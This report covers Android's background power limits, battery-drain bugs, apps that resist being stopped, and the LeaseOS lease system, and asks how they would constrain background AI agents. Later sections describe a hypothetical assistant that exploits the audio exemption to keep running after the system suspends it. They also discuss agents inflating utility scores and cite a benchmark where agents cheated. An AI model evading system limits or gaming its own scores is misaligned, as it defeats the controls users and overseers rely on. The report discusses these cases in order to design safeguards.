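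From February 2027, Google will also judge Play Store apps by how much memory they use. Its *Play Console technical quality requirements* sets a background threshold of 1 GB on phones with 4 GB of memory, and an app fails if more than a tenth of its measurements exceed that. An agent that keeps a local model in memory between tasks could easily go over the threshold. However, the threshold covers only memory the app allocates for itself, so a model read directly from a file on the phone might largely not count towards it.

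Android 17 also gives developers more information about what the system has done to their apps. Google describes a function that reports why a job has been waiting and for how long, for example 60 seconds because the phone was not charging. Another feature saves diagnostic data when the system kills an app for excessive processor use. Agents could use this information too. An agent that learned its job was waiting for a charger could leave the job in the queue instead of looking for another way to run it.

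A new form of while-idle alarm is meant for apps that hold a continuous wake lock to perform periodic tasks. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 3* (2026) found Google's announcement contradictory because it presented the alarm as a way to reduce wake locks but recommended it for apps that rely on continuous ones. The recommendation makes sense if the alarm replaces the lock. For example, a messaging app could let the phone sleep between checks and have the alarm wake it for each one.

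### The store penalty (2026)

These rules all act on the phone, but since 1 March 2026 Google has also penalised apps in the Play Store for keeping phones awake. Google's *Raising the bar on battery performance* defines a user session as excessive if the app holds partial wake locks for more than two hours in total within 24 hours. An app crosses the threshold when 5% of its sessions over 28 days are excessive.

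When measuring wake lock use, Google ignores time when the screen is on or the user has the app open, but it counts locks held during a foreground service. Google's *Excessive partial wake locks* exempts locks that Android creates for audio, location or user-initiated data transfers, but not locks that the scheduler holds for an app's ordinary jobs. An app that crosses the threshold may disappear from recommendations and other places where people discover apps, according to Google's *Battery Technical Quality Enforcement is Here* (2026). Its store page may also warn of higher battery use than expected because of background activity, wording reported in heise's *Google now warns about apps that consume too much power* (2026).

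The penalty changes the developer's incentives because new customers will see a warning on the store page that identifies the app as the cause of a flat battery.

It protects the individual user much less. Suppose an assistant has a million users, each with one session a day, and a fault keeps the phone awake all night for the same 40,000 of them. Only 4% of its sessions are excessive, so the assistant passes. The penalty also doesn't stop the app from running, and it has little effect on a preinstalled assistant, which doesn't depend on store recommendations to find users.

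The best-documented result comes from WHOOP, which makes a fitness-tracking wristband. *WHOOP vs. Android Wake Locks*, by Saini, Jagetia and Tuteja, describes how Google contacted the company in late 2025 because about 15% of its app's sessions kept the phone awake excessively. The company had noticed no problem in its reviews or support requests. Two background jobs were responsible. When the wristband was disconnected, both waited for a signal that never came, which kept the phone awake until the scheduler stopped them.

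WHOOP rewrote the job that contributed more to the problem so that it checked whether the wristband was connected and ended at once if it was not. Together with a fix to the other job, this cut excessive sessions to under 1%. The average run fell from about 35 seconds to 3. Google reports that the drop came within 30 days. An agent could easily have the same fault, for instance if it kept the device awake while waiting for a reply from a website that was down.

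Saini and colleagues estimate that the fault had used an extra 0.3% to 1.3% of the battery in each affected session, based on typical power figures for Android phones rather than a measurement. The saving was therefore probably small for any one user, which would explain why nobody had complained. heise also reports Google's statement that some other apps have improved, but gives no figures for the whole store.

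There is also little independent evidence on the older rules. Google's pages on Doze and the standby buckets describe the restrictions in detail but give no figure for the battery life they save. Given how they work, the restrictions very likely save some, but the amount must depend heavily on which apps are installed and how long the phone lies unused.

### A half-hourly agent under these rules

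An agent that wakes every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval, runs 48 times a day, so it reaches the store's two-hour threshold if it holds a partial wake lock for two and a half minutes each time. Holding the lock for 3 minutes a run puts the agent over the threshold, at 144 minutes a day, while 2 minutes a run keeps it under, at 96.

Screen time can change the result. If the user has the screen on for five hours a day, only about 38 of the runs count, and the total for three-minute runs falls to 114 minutes. The same agent could therefore pass on heavily used phones and fail on phones that are rarely used.

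The developer could also keep the run at three minutes but hold the wake lock for less of it. If the model runs in a data centre, the agent may spend two of those minutes waiting for replies. Google says that arriving data wakes the processor by itself, so an app does not need a lock while it listens. Outside Doze, the agent could release its lock while it waits and hold it for only 48 minutes a day.

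The standby buckets would restrict the agent much more than the store does, at least if it used ordinary jobs, as Google recommends. The scheduler accepts repeating jobs at intervals of 15 minutes or more, so a half-hourly schedule is allowed. The table shows how many complete runs would fit into the quotas on a phone that is not charging:

| Bucket | Three-minute runs a day | Two-minute runs a day |
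|---|---|---|
| Active | 48 | 48 |
| Working set | 18 | 30 |
| Frequent | 6 | 10 |
| Rare | 3, without network access | 5, without network access |
| Restricted | 1 session, without network access | 1 session, without network access |

Apps in the working set bucket could run ordinary and expedited jobs for a combined total of at most 75 minutes a day. The store's limit therefore matters mainly for apps in the active bucket and for apps that take wake locks themselves.

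Alarms restrict the agent less than jobs do, because their quotas limit how often the app wakes the phone, not how long the phone stays awake. The "frequent" bucket allows two alarms an hour, enough for the full half-hourly schedule, while jobs in that bucket would allow only six three-minute runs. If the agent took its own wake lock after each alarm, the store penalty might be the only limit on total wake time, and it applies weeks later.

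Doze would interrupt this schedule overnight. If the phone lay unplugged on a table from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the agent would be due to run 16 times. If maintenance windows came after one, three and seven hours, a job-based agent would run only three times. If it ran on schedule for the rest of the day, it would hold its locks for a total of 105 minutes instead of 144, so it would pass the store's test even with three-minute runs.

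If the agent switched to while-idle alarms, it would wake every half hour, but Android would lift the Doze restrictions for only about ten seconds each time. That is long enough to show a calendar reminder but too short to finish a three-minute run, so the switch would not restore the whole schedule. If the user exempted the agent from Doze, it could keep its wake lock and network connection, and all 16 runs would go ahead.

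If the phone were charging overnight, Doze would not start and most of the bucket limits would not apply, so the agent could run as planned on wall power. Developers can tell the scheduler to run a job only while the phone is charging. For work that can wait, such as sorting old photos, this protects the next day's battery better than any of the quotas.

None of these limits distinguishes between light and heavy work. An agent might hold a wake lock for 96 minutes on a phone that would otherwise sleep all day. By Apple's rough ratios, if the processor is idle while the agent waits for a remote model, the phone uses 1.6 times as much energy that day as it would asleep. If the agent runs a local model that keeps the processor fully busy, the phone uses 7.6 times as much. The agent passes the store's test in both cases, and Android's job quotas would treat them the same way.

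### Phone makers' own restrictions

An agent that follows all of Google's rules may still stop working on some phones, because manufacturers add restrictions of their own. Developers have complained about this for years. Don't kill my app, a website by the developers of the sleep tracker Sleep as Android, ranks manufacturers by how aggressively their phones stop background apps and explains how users can switch the restrictions off. The developers object that the restrictions break legitimate apps, so that an alarm may fail to ring or a sleep tracker may lose half the night's data, and the user blames the app. Developers cannot fix this by following Android's documentation, because these restrictions differ between manufacturers and are often undocumented.

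Matei (2026), in *You can prevent One UI from halting background apps and games*, warns that aggressive battery management on Samsung phones can still kill background processes. Samsung also helped Google develop the wake-lock measure. Manufacturers have a reasonable motive for these restrictions, since customers may blame the phone if the battery doesn't last.

Google has responded mainly through its compatibility rules, which phones must meet to count as Android-compatible. The Android Open Source Project's *8.3. Power-Saving Modes* forbids manufacturers to change how Doze starts or how it wakes the phone, how many standby buckets there are, or how the system limits jobs, alarms and network access in each bucket. Another part of the rules requires manufacturers that add harsher restrictions to list the affected apps and let the user lift the restriction on each one.

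The Android Open Source Project's guidance on app restrictions explicitly allows manufacturers to keep using their own methods. It lists extra restrictions they may add, such as preventing an app from restarting itself, though it calls one of them "highly risky". Google also tells developers that each manufacturer may use its own algorithm to sort apps into buckets. Two phones with identical quotas for each bucket can therefore treat the same agent very differently. A setting that lifts these restrictions helps only users who realise that the phone, not the app, is causing the problem.

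Stopping an agent without warning could do more harm than stopping a sleep tracker. If the phone kills an agent after it sends an email but before it records doing so, the agent may send the email again on its next run. An agent for Android therefore needs to save its progress after every step that has an effect outside the phone, and check what it has already done before it resumes.

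## Apps that drained batteries and resisted being stopped

Android's background limits were largely a response to apps that kept phones awake. Some apps did this because of bugs, and others because their developers wanted them to keep running. Studies from 2012 to 2020 suggest that both causes were common, but none shows how much of the wasted energy came from each.

### No-sleep bugs

Most of a phone's components, including the processor, screen and GPS receiver, stay off until an app switches them on. The app must later let them go back to sleep. A coding mistake that leaves a component on is called a no-sleep bug. Purdue University's *'No-sleep energy bugs' drain smartphone batteries* (2012) announced the first systematic study of these bugs, by Abhinav Pathak and three colleagues.

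An app with such a bug keeps working normally, so its user may notice nothing until the battery is empty. On a Google Nexus One, a 2010 phone, a partial wake lock drained up to 5% of the battery an hour even if the app did nothing with it, because the Wi-Fi chip and other programs kept running while the processor was awake. A GPS receiver left on drained about 15% an hour. A charge that normally lasted 15 hours lasted about nine with the processor kept awake and about five with the GPS on.

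Newer phones probably lose much less. WHOOP estimated that its wake-lock fault used at most 1.3% of the battery in an affected session. Two hours at the Nexus One's rate would have used 10%.

Pathak and colleagues searched 1.2 million posts on four phone forums, along with bug lists and the change histories of open-source apps. They sorted the bugs into three kinds:

| Kind of bug | What goes wrong | Example |
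|---|---|---|
| Missing release | On some route through the code, the app never releases the lock | Android's Exchange mail app kept its lock after some connection failures |
| Race | Two threads, parts of an app that run side by side, take and release the lock in the wrong order | Android's email app could end a sync with the lock still on |
| Dilation | The app releases the lock, but much too late | Google's backup service held its lock for up to an hour on a poor network |

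Missing releases were the most common bug. Races are harder to spot, because each thread looks correct by itself. For example, an app's main thread signals a second thread to stop and then releases the lock. The second thread, which was sleeping between syncs, wakes and takes the lock again as usual. It then reads the stop signal and exits, leaving no thread to release the lock.

### Finding the bugs automatically

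To find missing releases, Pathak and colleagues used a method from compilers called reaching definitions. Their tool treats taking a lock as setting a variable to 1 and releasing it as setting the variable to 0. It divides the program into blocks and works out which of these assignments could still be in force at the end of each block B:

OUT(B) = GEN(B) ∪ (IN(B) − KILL(B))

IN(B) is the set of assignments that could be in force when the block starts. KILL(B) is the set the block overwrites, and GEN(B) is the set it makes. The tool repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing. If an assignment of 1 can still be in force at the end of the program, at least one path through the code leaves the lock on.

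Suppose a mail app takes a lock, contacts its server and releases the lock. If the connection fails, the app skips the release, records the error and ends. The normal route ends with a 0, but the error route ends with a 1, so the tool reports a bug.

The researchers collected 500 Android apps, of which 187 directly controlled the power of a component. They could fully convert only 86 of these back into readable code. The tool flagged 55 of the 86, and the researchers checked these by hand, confirming bugs in 42 and finding that the other 13 were false alarms. They found no bugs by hand that the tool had missed.

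In 26 of the 42 apps, the developer released the component only when the app finally exited. Android usually keeps an app in memory after the user leaves it, so that exit may not come for a long time. Another 12 apps failed to release the lock on some branch or after an error. The programmer had simply forgotten the release in only three apps.

Purdue University counted 42 faulty apps out of 187, or 22%, but the tool never examined 101 of those 187. Among the 86 it did examine, the rate was 49%. Even that probably overstates how common the bugs were, because the researchers deliberately included apps with known faults. Without the 12 apps known to have bugs, the rate was 41% (30 of 74). The method also shows only that an app could take a faulty route, not how often it does. A bug that appears only when a mail server sends a malformed reply may never affect most users.

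Google built a version of the check into its tools for Android developers two months after the paper came out, according to *15 Representative Papers*, a list by Charlie Hu, one of Pathak's co-authors. The check would help with missing releases but not necessarily with dilation. WHOOP's fault was closer to dilation, since the scheduler eventually stopped the jobs that kept the phone awake. WHOOP had to combine several sources of data to trace the fault to one piece of code that malfunctioned in one state of the device.

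*Detecting and Diagnosing Energy Issues for Mobile Applications* (2019) examined 134 energy issues in 27 open-source Android apps. Besides no-sleep bugs, the main causes were unnecessary work, operations that ran too often, and background processing that achieved nothing. An app could release every lock correctly and still drain the battery by refreshing a map that nobody was looking at. The apps were already known to be inefficient, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of error than of how common they are.

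### Background energy use on 2,000 phones

Purdue University's *New tool reduces smartphone battery drain by intelligently suppressing background activities* (2015) describes a study that came closer to measuring how much energy phones lose in practice, which faults in code do not reveal. Xiaomeng Chen and colleagues at Purdue, Intel and the start-up Mobile Enerlytics analysed 2,000 Samsung Galaxy S3 and S4 phones in everyday use, on 191 mobile networks in 61 countries.

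The phones in the study used 45.9% of their daily energy while the screen was off, and apps that woke up and ran in the background accounted for 28.9%. The announcement does not specify whether the second figure is a share of the whole day's energy or only of the screen-off energy. The whole day is more likely, because Chen's doctoral thesis, *Smartphone Energy Drain in the Wild*, gives a similar figure of 24% of the battery for background activity on 1,520 phones. If so, background apps used nearly two thirds of the screen-off energy.

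Limits on apps could not have saved most of the remaining energy. A phone with its screen off still checks the mobile network for calls and data every 1.28 seconds and exchanges signals with its Wi-Fi access point about five times a second. Chen's thesis attributes 12.5% of daily energy use to maintaining the mobile connection.

To find out how much of the background activity was useful, Chen and colleagues built HUSH, a program that scores each app's background activity separately for each user. If someone often opens Facebook and responds to its notifications, HUSH treats the app's background updates as useful. If someone else rarely looks at them, HUSH suppresses the updates while the screen is off.

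HUSH saved 15.7%, but the published accounts disagree about what this is a percentage of. If background apps used 28.9% of the day's energy, the possible readings differ by a factor of more than three:

| What the 15.7% refers to | Where this reading appears | Saving in the day's energy | Part of the background apps' energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used by background apps | One passage of the announcement | 4.5% | 16% |
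| Energy used with the screen off | The paper's abstract | 7.2% | 25% |
| All energy used in the day | Hu's comments | 15.7% | 54% |

A quarter is the best single estimate of how much background energy went to activity the user had little use for, because the abstract describes the result most precisely. HUSH's measure of usefulness can also mislead, since a backup program may matter a great deal to someone who never opens it. Hu's list describes Android's App Standby as very similar to HUSH, and App Standby has the same weakness.

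In the companion study of 1,520 phones, the researchers recorded what each phone was doing and used a model to estimate each app's energy use, rather than measuring it directly. According to WPI's *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing*, a set of course slides about that study, the model's error was about 10% with the screen on and 4% to 5% with it off. That is accurate enough for the main finding. The choice of participants is a bigger concern, because Scientific American reported that the study collected its data through the researchers' own energy-saving app. People who install such an app may have worse battery problems than other users, or may already have removed the worst apps.

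Hu blamed the drain on software bugs, specifically developers' misuse of wake locks. The energy figures alone do not establish this, because they count intended background activity as well as bugs. For example, they include the energy used by a news app designed to download headlines every ten minutes overnight. *Selectively Taming Background Android Apps to Improve Battery Lifetime*, which presents a system called TAMER, gives a more balanced description, placing background work on a range from useful but overly aggressive tasks, such as frequent checks for messages, to outright bugs.

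### Facebook's silent audio

In October 2015, iPhone users noticed that Facebook's app was draining their batteries even when they were not using it. MacStories' *The Background Data and Battery Usage of Facebook's iOS App* described one phone on which iOS recorded, over seven days, five hours of Facebook on the screen and another eleven hours of background audio. The phone's owner had turned off Background App Refresh, the setting that lets apps update themselves in the background.

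The setting made no difference because iOS has a separate exemption for sound. iOS normally suspends an app soon after the user leaves it, but an app that is playing music can open an audio session and keep running, since people expect to listen while they do something else. MacStories guessed that Facebook kept a silent session open after playing a video. Videos in the app started automatically by default, so a user could trigger this by scrolling past one.

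Other observations fitted this guess. Michael Tsai's blog (2015) collected reactions from developers and users, including one who had to force the app to quit before the volume buttons would control the ringer again. Another commentator, Landon Fuller, pointed out that outsiders could not confirm what the app was doing without breaking the iPhone's software protections. According to The Next Web's *Facebook explains its recent battery drain issues* (2015), some people suspected that Facebook was testing an always-on listening service or eavesdropping on conversations.

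Ari Grant, an engineering manager at Facebook, then gave two causes. The first was a "CPU spin" in the app's network code, meaning a loop that repeated the same check without progress. In the post, which eWeek quoted, Grant compared the loop to a child in a car who keeps asking "Are we there yet?" The second was the audio session, which sometimes stayed open after the user watched a video and left the app, using extra energy by keeping the app awake. Grant called this unintentional and wrote that the app was not doing anything while it was awake, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Says They’ve Partially Fixed the iOS App’s Egregious Battery Drain*.

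Snyder (2015) reported in *Facebook has finally fixed its app from draining people's batteries* that Facebook had released an update with fixes. Grant called the improvements to the loop a start and promised to remove background audio completely.

This explanation accounts for the eleven hours, but it comes from the company itself. Pixel Envy found the audio bug "rather curious", and a silent session would have helped the app have fresh content ready when the user returned. A record of the app's network traffic during those sessions would help show whether the bug was accidental. If the app regularly downloaded posts while it was silent, Grant's statement that it was doing nothing would be wrong, but if it sent and received almost nothing, error would be the better explanation. The published observations come from a few users and contain no such record.

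An Android app that kept its phone awake for eleven hours a week, or about 94 minutes a day, would stay below the two-hour threshold that Google now uses in the Play Store. Google also doesn't count locks that Android creates for audio. The current rule might therefore miss a case much like this one.

### Apps built to stay alive

Phone makers close background apps to save energy, and some developers respond by looking for ways to keep theirs running. Their motive is clear, because they add code specifically to stop the system from closing their apps. *Demystifying diehard Android apps* (2020) calls these "diehard" apps.

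The study identified 12 such methods. In general, an app can try to keep running by making itself look more important to the system than it is, so that the system closes other apps first, or by arranging to be restarted after the system closes it. The second approach is especially problematic on a phone, because repeatedly closing and restarting an app can use more energy than leaving it running.

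The researchers built a detector and ran it on more than 80,000 apps from Google Play. About 21%, or roughly 17,000 apps, used at least one of the methods. The researchers reported that the detector raised few false alarms and missed few diehard apps.

However, finding one of these methods in an app's code does not show how much energy the app used or whether staying alive was unreasonable. A messaging app might use one because a phone maker's undocumented restrictions had delayed its messages. Some developers may not have known about the code, if it came with an advertising or notification library they had added for another purpose. The 21% is therefore the share of apps that contained the means to resist being stopped, not the share whose developers set out to waste energy.

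The figure also predates Android's limits on foreground services and exact alarms, which should have made some older methods less effective. Developers still have a reason to look for new methods, because phone makers still close apps unpredictably.

### Why exemptions become loopholes

Most of the faults that researchers traced to a cause were errors, partly because they were looking for errors. Pathak and colleagues searched forums for bugs and built a tool to detect them, and a developer who keeps an app awake on purpose will not report it as a fault. The results for diehard apps show that incentives also mattered in about one app in five. This share cannot be compared directly with the share of apps that had bugs, since the bugs found in 49% of 86 apps might rarely occur and the code found in 21% of 80,000 apps might rarely run. Many apps could also have had both.

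Stopping every app as soon as the user leaves it would end most background drain, but it would also end music, navigation and phone calls. The system therefore has to make exceptions, usually based on what an app requests rather than what it then does. For example, iOS could detect that Facebook had an open audio session but apparently did not check whether the app was playing any sound.

An exemption of this kind can fail by accident, as Grant says happened at Facebook, or because a developer exploits it. Either way, the phone stays awake for something the app is not doing. The remedy is largely the same, since the system could end an audio session after a few minutes of silence. This would have limited Facebook's drain even if Grant's account was wrong. A determined developer could probably defeat a simple check for silence, but that would take deliberate effort, which would be harder to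 call a mistake. LeaseOS, a research system for Android, applies a similar test to other resources by checking whether an app uses what it holds.

If the system records which exemption an app uses, outsiders can also see how the app keeps running in the background. The battery screen labeled Facebook's app "background audio", which showed users the exemption it was using. A figure for the app's total energy use would have shown only that it used a lot.

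TAMER instead limits how often events can wake apps, whatever the reason. In tests with popular Android apps, it reduced the effects of known energy bugs while keeping most of the apps' functions. Limiting wakeups suits an app that checks for messages too often. By itself, it would help less with an app that keeps a silent audio session open all night, because that app wakes once and then never sleeps.

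### Where the analogy to agents holds

An agent that writes its own scripts can make the same kinds of errors as a human programmer, such as failing to release a lock. Ash's two endless scripts had the same basic fault as a no-sleep bug, because each started something with nothing in place to end it. But an app's developer can test one program before millions of people install it, while an agent may write a new script on each user's device that no one else ever runs or reads.

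The phone could check such scripts before they run. Pathak and colleagues' tool took only three seconds to analyse an app with about 300 lines of code. But it would probably miss the fault in a script like Ash's, because it looks for wake locks that are still on when a program ends. If one of Ash's scripts had taken a wake lock and then looped forever, it would never have reached the end, and the tool would have reported nothing. A time limit would catch the script however its code was written.

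The comparison with diehard apps is looser. The code that keeps those apps running was added before release, so a store can look for it. An agent might find the same method while it is running. Suppose a user tells an assistant to report any reply from a landlord immediately, but the system keeps suspending the assistant's script. The assistant looks for the cause, reads that apps with an open audio session can continue in the background, and opens one. The assistant's developer never intended this, and a scan before installation would find only an ordinary ability to play sound.

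This is harder on a phone than on a computer where the agent can run any command. On current versions of Android, an app has to declare each type of foreground service in advance, so a model cannot simply add media playback to an app that lacks it. But many assistants have a good reason to play sound, such as reading messages aloud, and those assistants could already misuse the exemption.

None of the studies of battery drain involved agents, and Shapira and colleagues' agents rarely extended their own work without explicit instructions, so it is uncertain how often an agent would look for such a route. The possibility still matters because it changes who can fix the problem. Facebook could fix its app by updating the same code on every phone. An agent's workaround may exist only in one session on one device, and the agent may find a different one in another session. Blocking the audio route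 would not stop an agent that used location tracking instead, but a cap on its total wake time would cover both.

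## Leases that expire unless the resource is put to use: LeaseOS

*A Case for Lease-Based, Utilitarian Resource Management on Mobile Devices* (Hu, Liu and Huang, 2019) describes LeaseOS, a research version of Android that tracks what an app does with a resource as well as how long the app holds it. A cap on wake time alone would stop an assistant that kept a phone awake all night, but it could also stop a fitness tracker halfway through a long run.

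Leases come from distributed computing, where a server lets a client rely on a cached copy of some data for a set term. If the client crashes, the server only has to wait for the term to end. On an ordinary Android phone, a wake lock generally lasts until the app releases it. LeaseOS grants the lock for a few seconds at a time and decides at the end of each term whether to renew it.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

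The researchers ran faulty apps on several phones and found that how long an app held a resource was a poor sign of whether it was faulty. The email app K-9 Mail held its wake lock about twice as long on one phone as on another, and healthy apps such as Pandora also held locks for long periods. Unlike the healthy apps, the faulty ones got little benefit from the resources they held.

The team then sorted 109 energy problems from 81 apps:

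| Kind | What the app does | Ratio that falls | Part of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent asking | Keeps requesting a resource but rarely gets it | Successful request time ÷ total request time | 11% |
| Long holding | Holds a resource but hardly uses it | Time in use ÷ time held | 21% |
| Low utility | Uses a resource heavily for work of little value | Utility score ÷ time in use | 26% |
| Excessive use | Does useful work but uses a lot of energy | None | 31% |

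The remaining 11% had no known cause. The paper puts unsuccessful time in the numerator of the first ratio, apparently by mistake, because the ratio would then rise when an app misbehaved.

LeaseOS acts only on the first three kinds, and about 80% of those cases were programming errors. In about half of the excessive-use cases, the developers had knowingly accepted higher energy use to gain something else, such as accuracy.

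### How LeaseOS measures use

Each resource needs its own measurements:

| Resource | Frequent asking | Long holding | Low utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake lock | Cannot occur, because Android grants the lock at once | Little processor time compared with the time the lock is held | Frequent severe errors in the app |
| Location | Long searches that rarely find a GPS signal | The app keeps receiving locations long after its screen has closed | Little distance moved |
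| Motion sensors | Cannot occur | The same test as for location | Few screen updates or user actions |

The utility score runs from 0 to 100, and a score below a threshold counts as low utility. Developers can add their own score. For example, TapAndTurn shows an icon when the user turns the phone, and tapping the icon rotates the screen. Its score is the percentage of these icons that the user taps.

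### One wake lock from grant to deferral

K-9 Mail had a fault that made it retry endlessly when the network or mail server failed, taking a wake lock each time. Under LeaseOS, its wake lock goes through these steps:

1. K-9 requests a wake lock. Android grants it, and LeaseOS creates a lease with a term of five seconds. The app needs no changes.
2. While the mail arrives normally, LeaseOS renews the lease at the end of each term. After 12 normal terms it lengthens the term to one minute, and after 120 to five minutes.
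3. The network drops, and K-9 starts to connect, fail and retry in a loop. The processor is busy, so the app passes the test for long holding, but the errors push its utility score below the threshold.
4. At the end of the term, LeaseOS defers the lease for 25 seconds by removing the lock from Android's list of active locks. If nothing else is keeping the phone awake, the phone goes to sleep and K-9 pauses in the middle of its loop.
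5. After 25 seconds, LeaseOS restores the lock for another five-second term. If the network is back, normal renewals resume.

If an app misbehaves continuously and LeaseOS detects it after one term, the app holds the resource for a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the time, where λ is the length of the deferral divided by the length of the term. The default λ is 5, so the app holds the resource for a sixth of the time. The formula was tested with an app that held a wake lock for 30 minutes without using it. With 30-second terms and 30-second deferrals, the holding time fell to 15 minutes. With three-minute terms and 30-second deferrals, it fell only to 26 minutes.

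### Results with faulty and healthy apps

The main test used 20 apps with known faults, each running for 30 minutes on a Google Pixel XL. The researchers compared LeaseOS with Doze and with the throttling rules of DefDroid, which restrict apps that hold resources for too long. Doze started by itself for only eight of the apps, so the researchers forced it on. The table averages their results by resource:

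| Resource the app wasted | Apps | Power saved by LeaseOS | By Doze | By throttling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 6 | 97% | 72% | 78% |
| Screen | 2 | 97% | 2% | 85% |
| Wi-Fi | 1 | 95% | 81% | 85% |
| GPS | 9 | 89% | 82% | 42% |
| Motion sensors | 2 | 88% | 66% | 71% |
| All | 20 | 93% | 70% | 62% |

LeaseOS cut K-9's power draw from 890 to 82 milliwatts. It did worst with MozStumbler, a location service, whose draw fell only from 122 to 68 milliwatts, and Doze saved more power on that app.

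For 18 of the 20 apps, the saving was larger than the 83% the formula predicts for the default settings. Something else must have contributed. Perhaps some apps did not resume work immediately after a pause.

LeaseOS itself added less than 1% to the phone's power use and at most 8 milliseconds to the response times of three test apps. In a test of mixed use with one faulty GPS app installed, the battery lasted 15 hours with LeaseOS instead of 12.

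In the researchers' tests, LeaseOS did not interrupt the fitness tracker RunKeeper, the music player Spotify or Haven, which monitors a room for intruders. Throttling based on time alone disrupted all three. One of the researchers also used a phone with LeaseOS for more than ten days without noticing a problem. These results are thin evidence for a system that would have to judge every app on a phone. Google's Play Store penalty still depends on how long an app holds its wake locks.

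### A background agent under LeaseOS

The LeaseOS evaluation did not include any AI agents, so the following is analysis based on its published rules. Suppose an assistant wakes every half hour, takes a wake lock and works through the user's messages:

| What the agent is doing | What LeaseOS would measure | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a model in a data centre | Lock held, processor nearly idle | Defer |
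| Running an endless script that sleeps between checks | Lock held, processor nearly idle | Defer |
| Running a model on the phone's accelerator | Lock held, main processor partly idle | Possibly defer, by mistake |
| Repeating a repair that keeps failing | Processor busy, few severe errors | Renew, by mistake |
| Writing a summary that nobody will read | Processor busy, no errors | Renew |

Deferring a waiting agent would save energy but could delay its response to each reply by up to 25 seconds, so a run with ten long waits could take four minutes longer. LeaseOS would have to count accelerator time as use of the wake lock, or it could stop useful work on the accelerator.

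The failing repair is a bigger problem, because LeaseOS counts errors that pass through Android's own software library. A test suite that reports a failed test has still run correctly, so Android registers no error. LeaseOS would probably have renewed the lease through most of the failed repairs in Pham and colleagues' experiment. A lease also doesn't limit total use, so a program that looks productive can continue indefinitely. Cinder's allowance did limit total use, but a program could waste energy until the allowance ran out. A system could use both, with the lease ending obvious waste early and the allowance limiting the rest.

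LeaseOS does not notify an app when it defers the app's lease. If the app requests the lock again during the deferral, the request appears to succeed. An agent would therefore receive no error message to work around, but it would also have no reason to postpone the job until the phone was charging.

### Judging work that the user may never read

If an assistant writes a summary at three in the morning and the user reads it at eight, the lease it ran under ended five hours before the summary became useful. Kadaboina knew of no earlier agent framework that estimated whether acting at a given wake-up was worthwhile, and suggested asking how much worse off this user would be if the agent did nothing now.

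*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, an agent that prepares answers between a user's questions. ProAct also cannot observe a task's benefit in advance, so it scores each possible task from 0 to 100 on relevance to the user, missing knowledge, added value and timeliness. It does the task only if the four scores average at least 60. Preparing slides for a meeting that the user has just scheduled might score 95, 80, 90 and 95, for an average of 90.

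In 200 simulated conversations, background research without such predictions used an extra 69,800 tokens per conversation and shortened it by 1%. With predictions, ProAct used 111,800 extra tokens and shortened the conversation by 15%. LeaseOS would measure heavy resource use in both cases and could not distinguish between them. Real users might benefit less, because the conversations were simulated and a language model judged the answers. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) also found that work done in advance helps more when the user's question is easier to predict.

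A better test than processor time would depend on the kind of output:

- **A repaired program.** The system can run tests that the agent cannot change and stop renewing the lease if several attempts bring no improvement.
- **A summary.** The system can check whether the user opened earlier ones. If the user read 2 of the last 30, the agent could write the next one on request instead of every night.
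- **A plan.** The system can check whether anyone carried out a step of it. In *ComputeWise* (2026), which deals with wasted GPU time, an agent must state what each job is for before the job starts. In one run, an early result showed that a method had missed its target, and a helper agent rejected the method within seven seconds.
- **Monitoring.** An agent that checks for urgent mail 48 times and finds none has still done its job. The system could instead ask whether checking less often would have made a difference. If no message in the past month needed an answer within two hours, a check every two hours would probably be enough.

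Asking users what they want is less reliable than it seems. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI draft, but urgency had little effect on their choices. The effort of writing the text mattered more. Systems built on people's stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored those preferences.

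The user's reactions are another signal. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), when the user declines a suggestion, the assistant Leon waits longer before making the next one, which works much like a deferral. However, a language model decides whether the user's reply was a refusal.

The agent's own report is the easiest signal to collect of whether a run was useful. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a wake-up tool with a "noop" flag, which the agent sets when it checks and finds nothing has changed. A system could wake the agent less often after several such reports, but it would rely on the agent to report that a run achieved nothing. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) instead describes an evaluator that runs as a separate process and checks outside evidence. If the evaluator rejects the work, the agent has to read the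 rejection at the start of its next cycle.

### Raising the score without doing the work

LeaseOS uses a developer's own score for an app only if the app's scores on LeaseOS's general measures are not too low, so a developer cannot simply give an idle app 100 points. But an app that holds a wake lock for no reason could raise its scores on these measures by running pointless calculations, which would waste more energy than holding the lock alone.

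Scores based on the user's attention have a similar weakness. If an assistant keeps its lease only when people open its summaries, alarming headlines help it as much as good summaries do. If a developer trained a model to make its leases last longer, the habit of writing alarming headlines would spread to every device that runs the model. An agent that can see its score could also discover during a single run that such headlines raise it.

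*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It tested nine AI agents on difficult tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step. Two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks because they found fewer of the opportunities and used fewer of those they found. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

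None of these tasks involved a lease, so the rates do not predict how often an assistant would try to inflate a utility score. They do suggest that the score should come from records the agent cannot edit. A fixed daily cap would also limit the damage, because an agent with an inflated score could use up its allowance but not enlarge it.

### Leases in newer systems for agents

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 give agents expiring grants, mostly for permissions or data rather than battery use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent should lease any permission beyond a small basic set. In its example, permission to read a code repository lasts up to 60 minutes and permission to write to it up to 20. Each permission uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it, and the agent can see how much its unused permissions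 are using. An agent that fixes a program and returns its permissions early uses 93 units, against 240 if it requests both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. These figures are illustrative, and the proposal is untested. A wake lock could work the same way, with the agent seeing its budget fall for every minute it keeps the phone awake.

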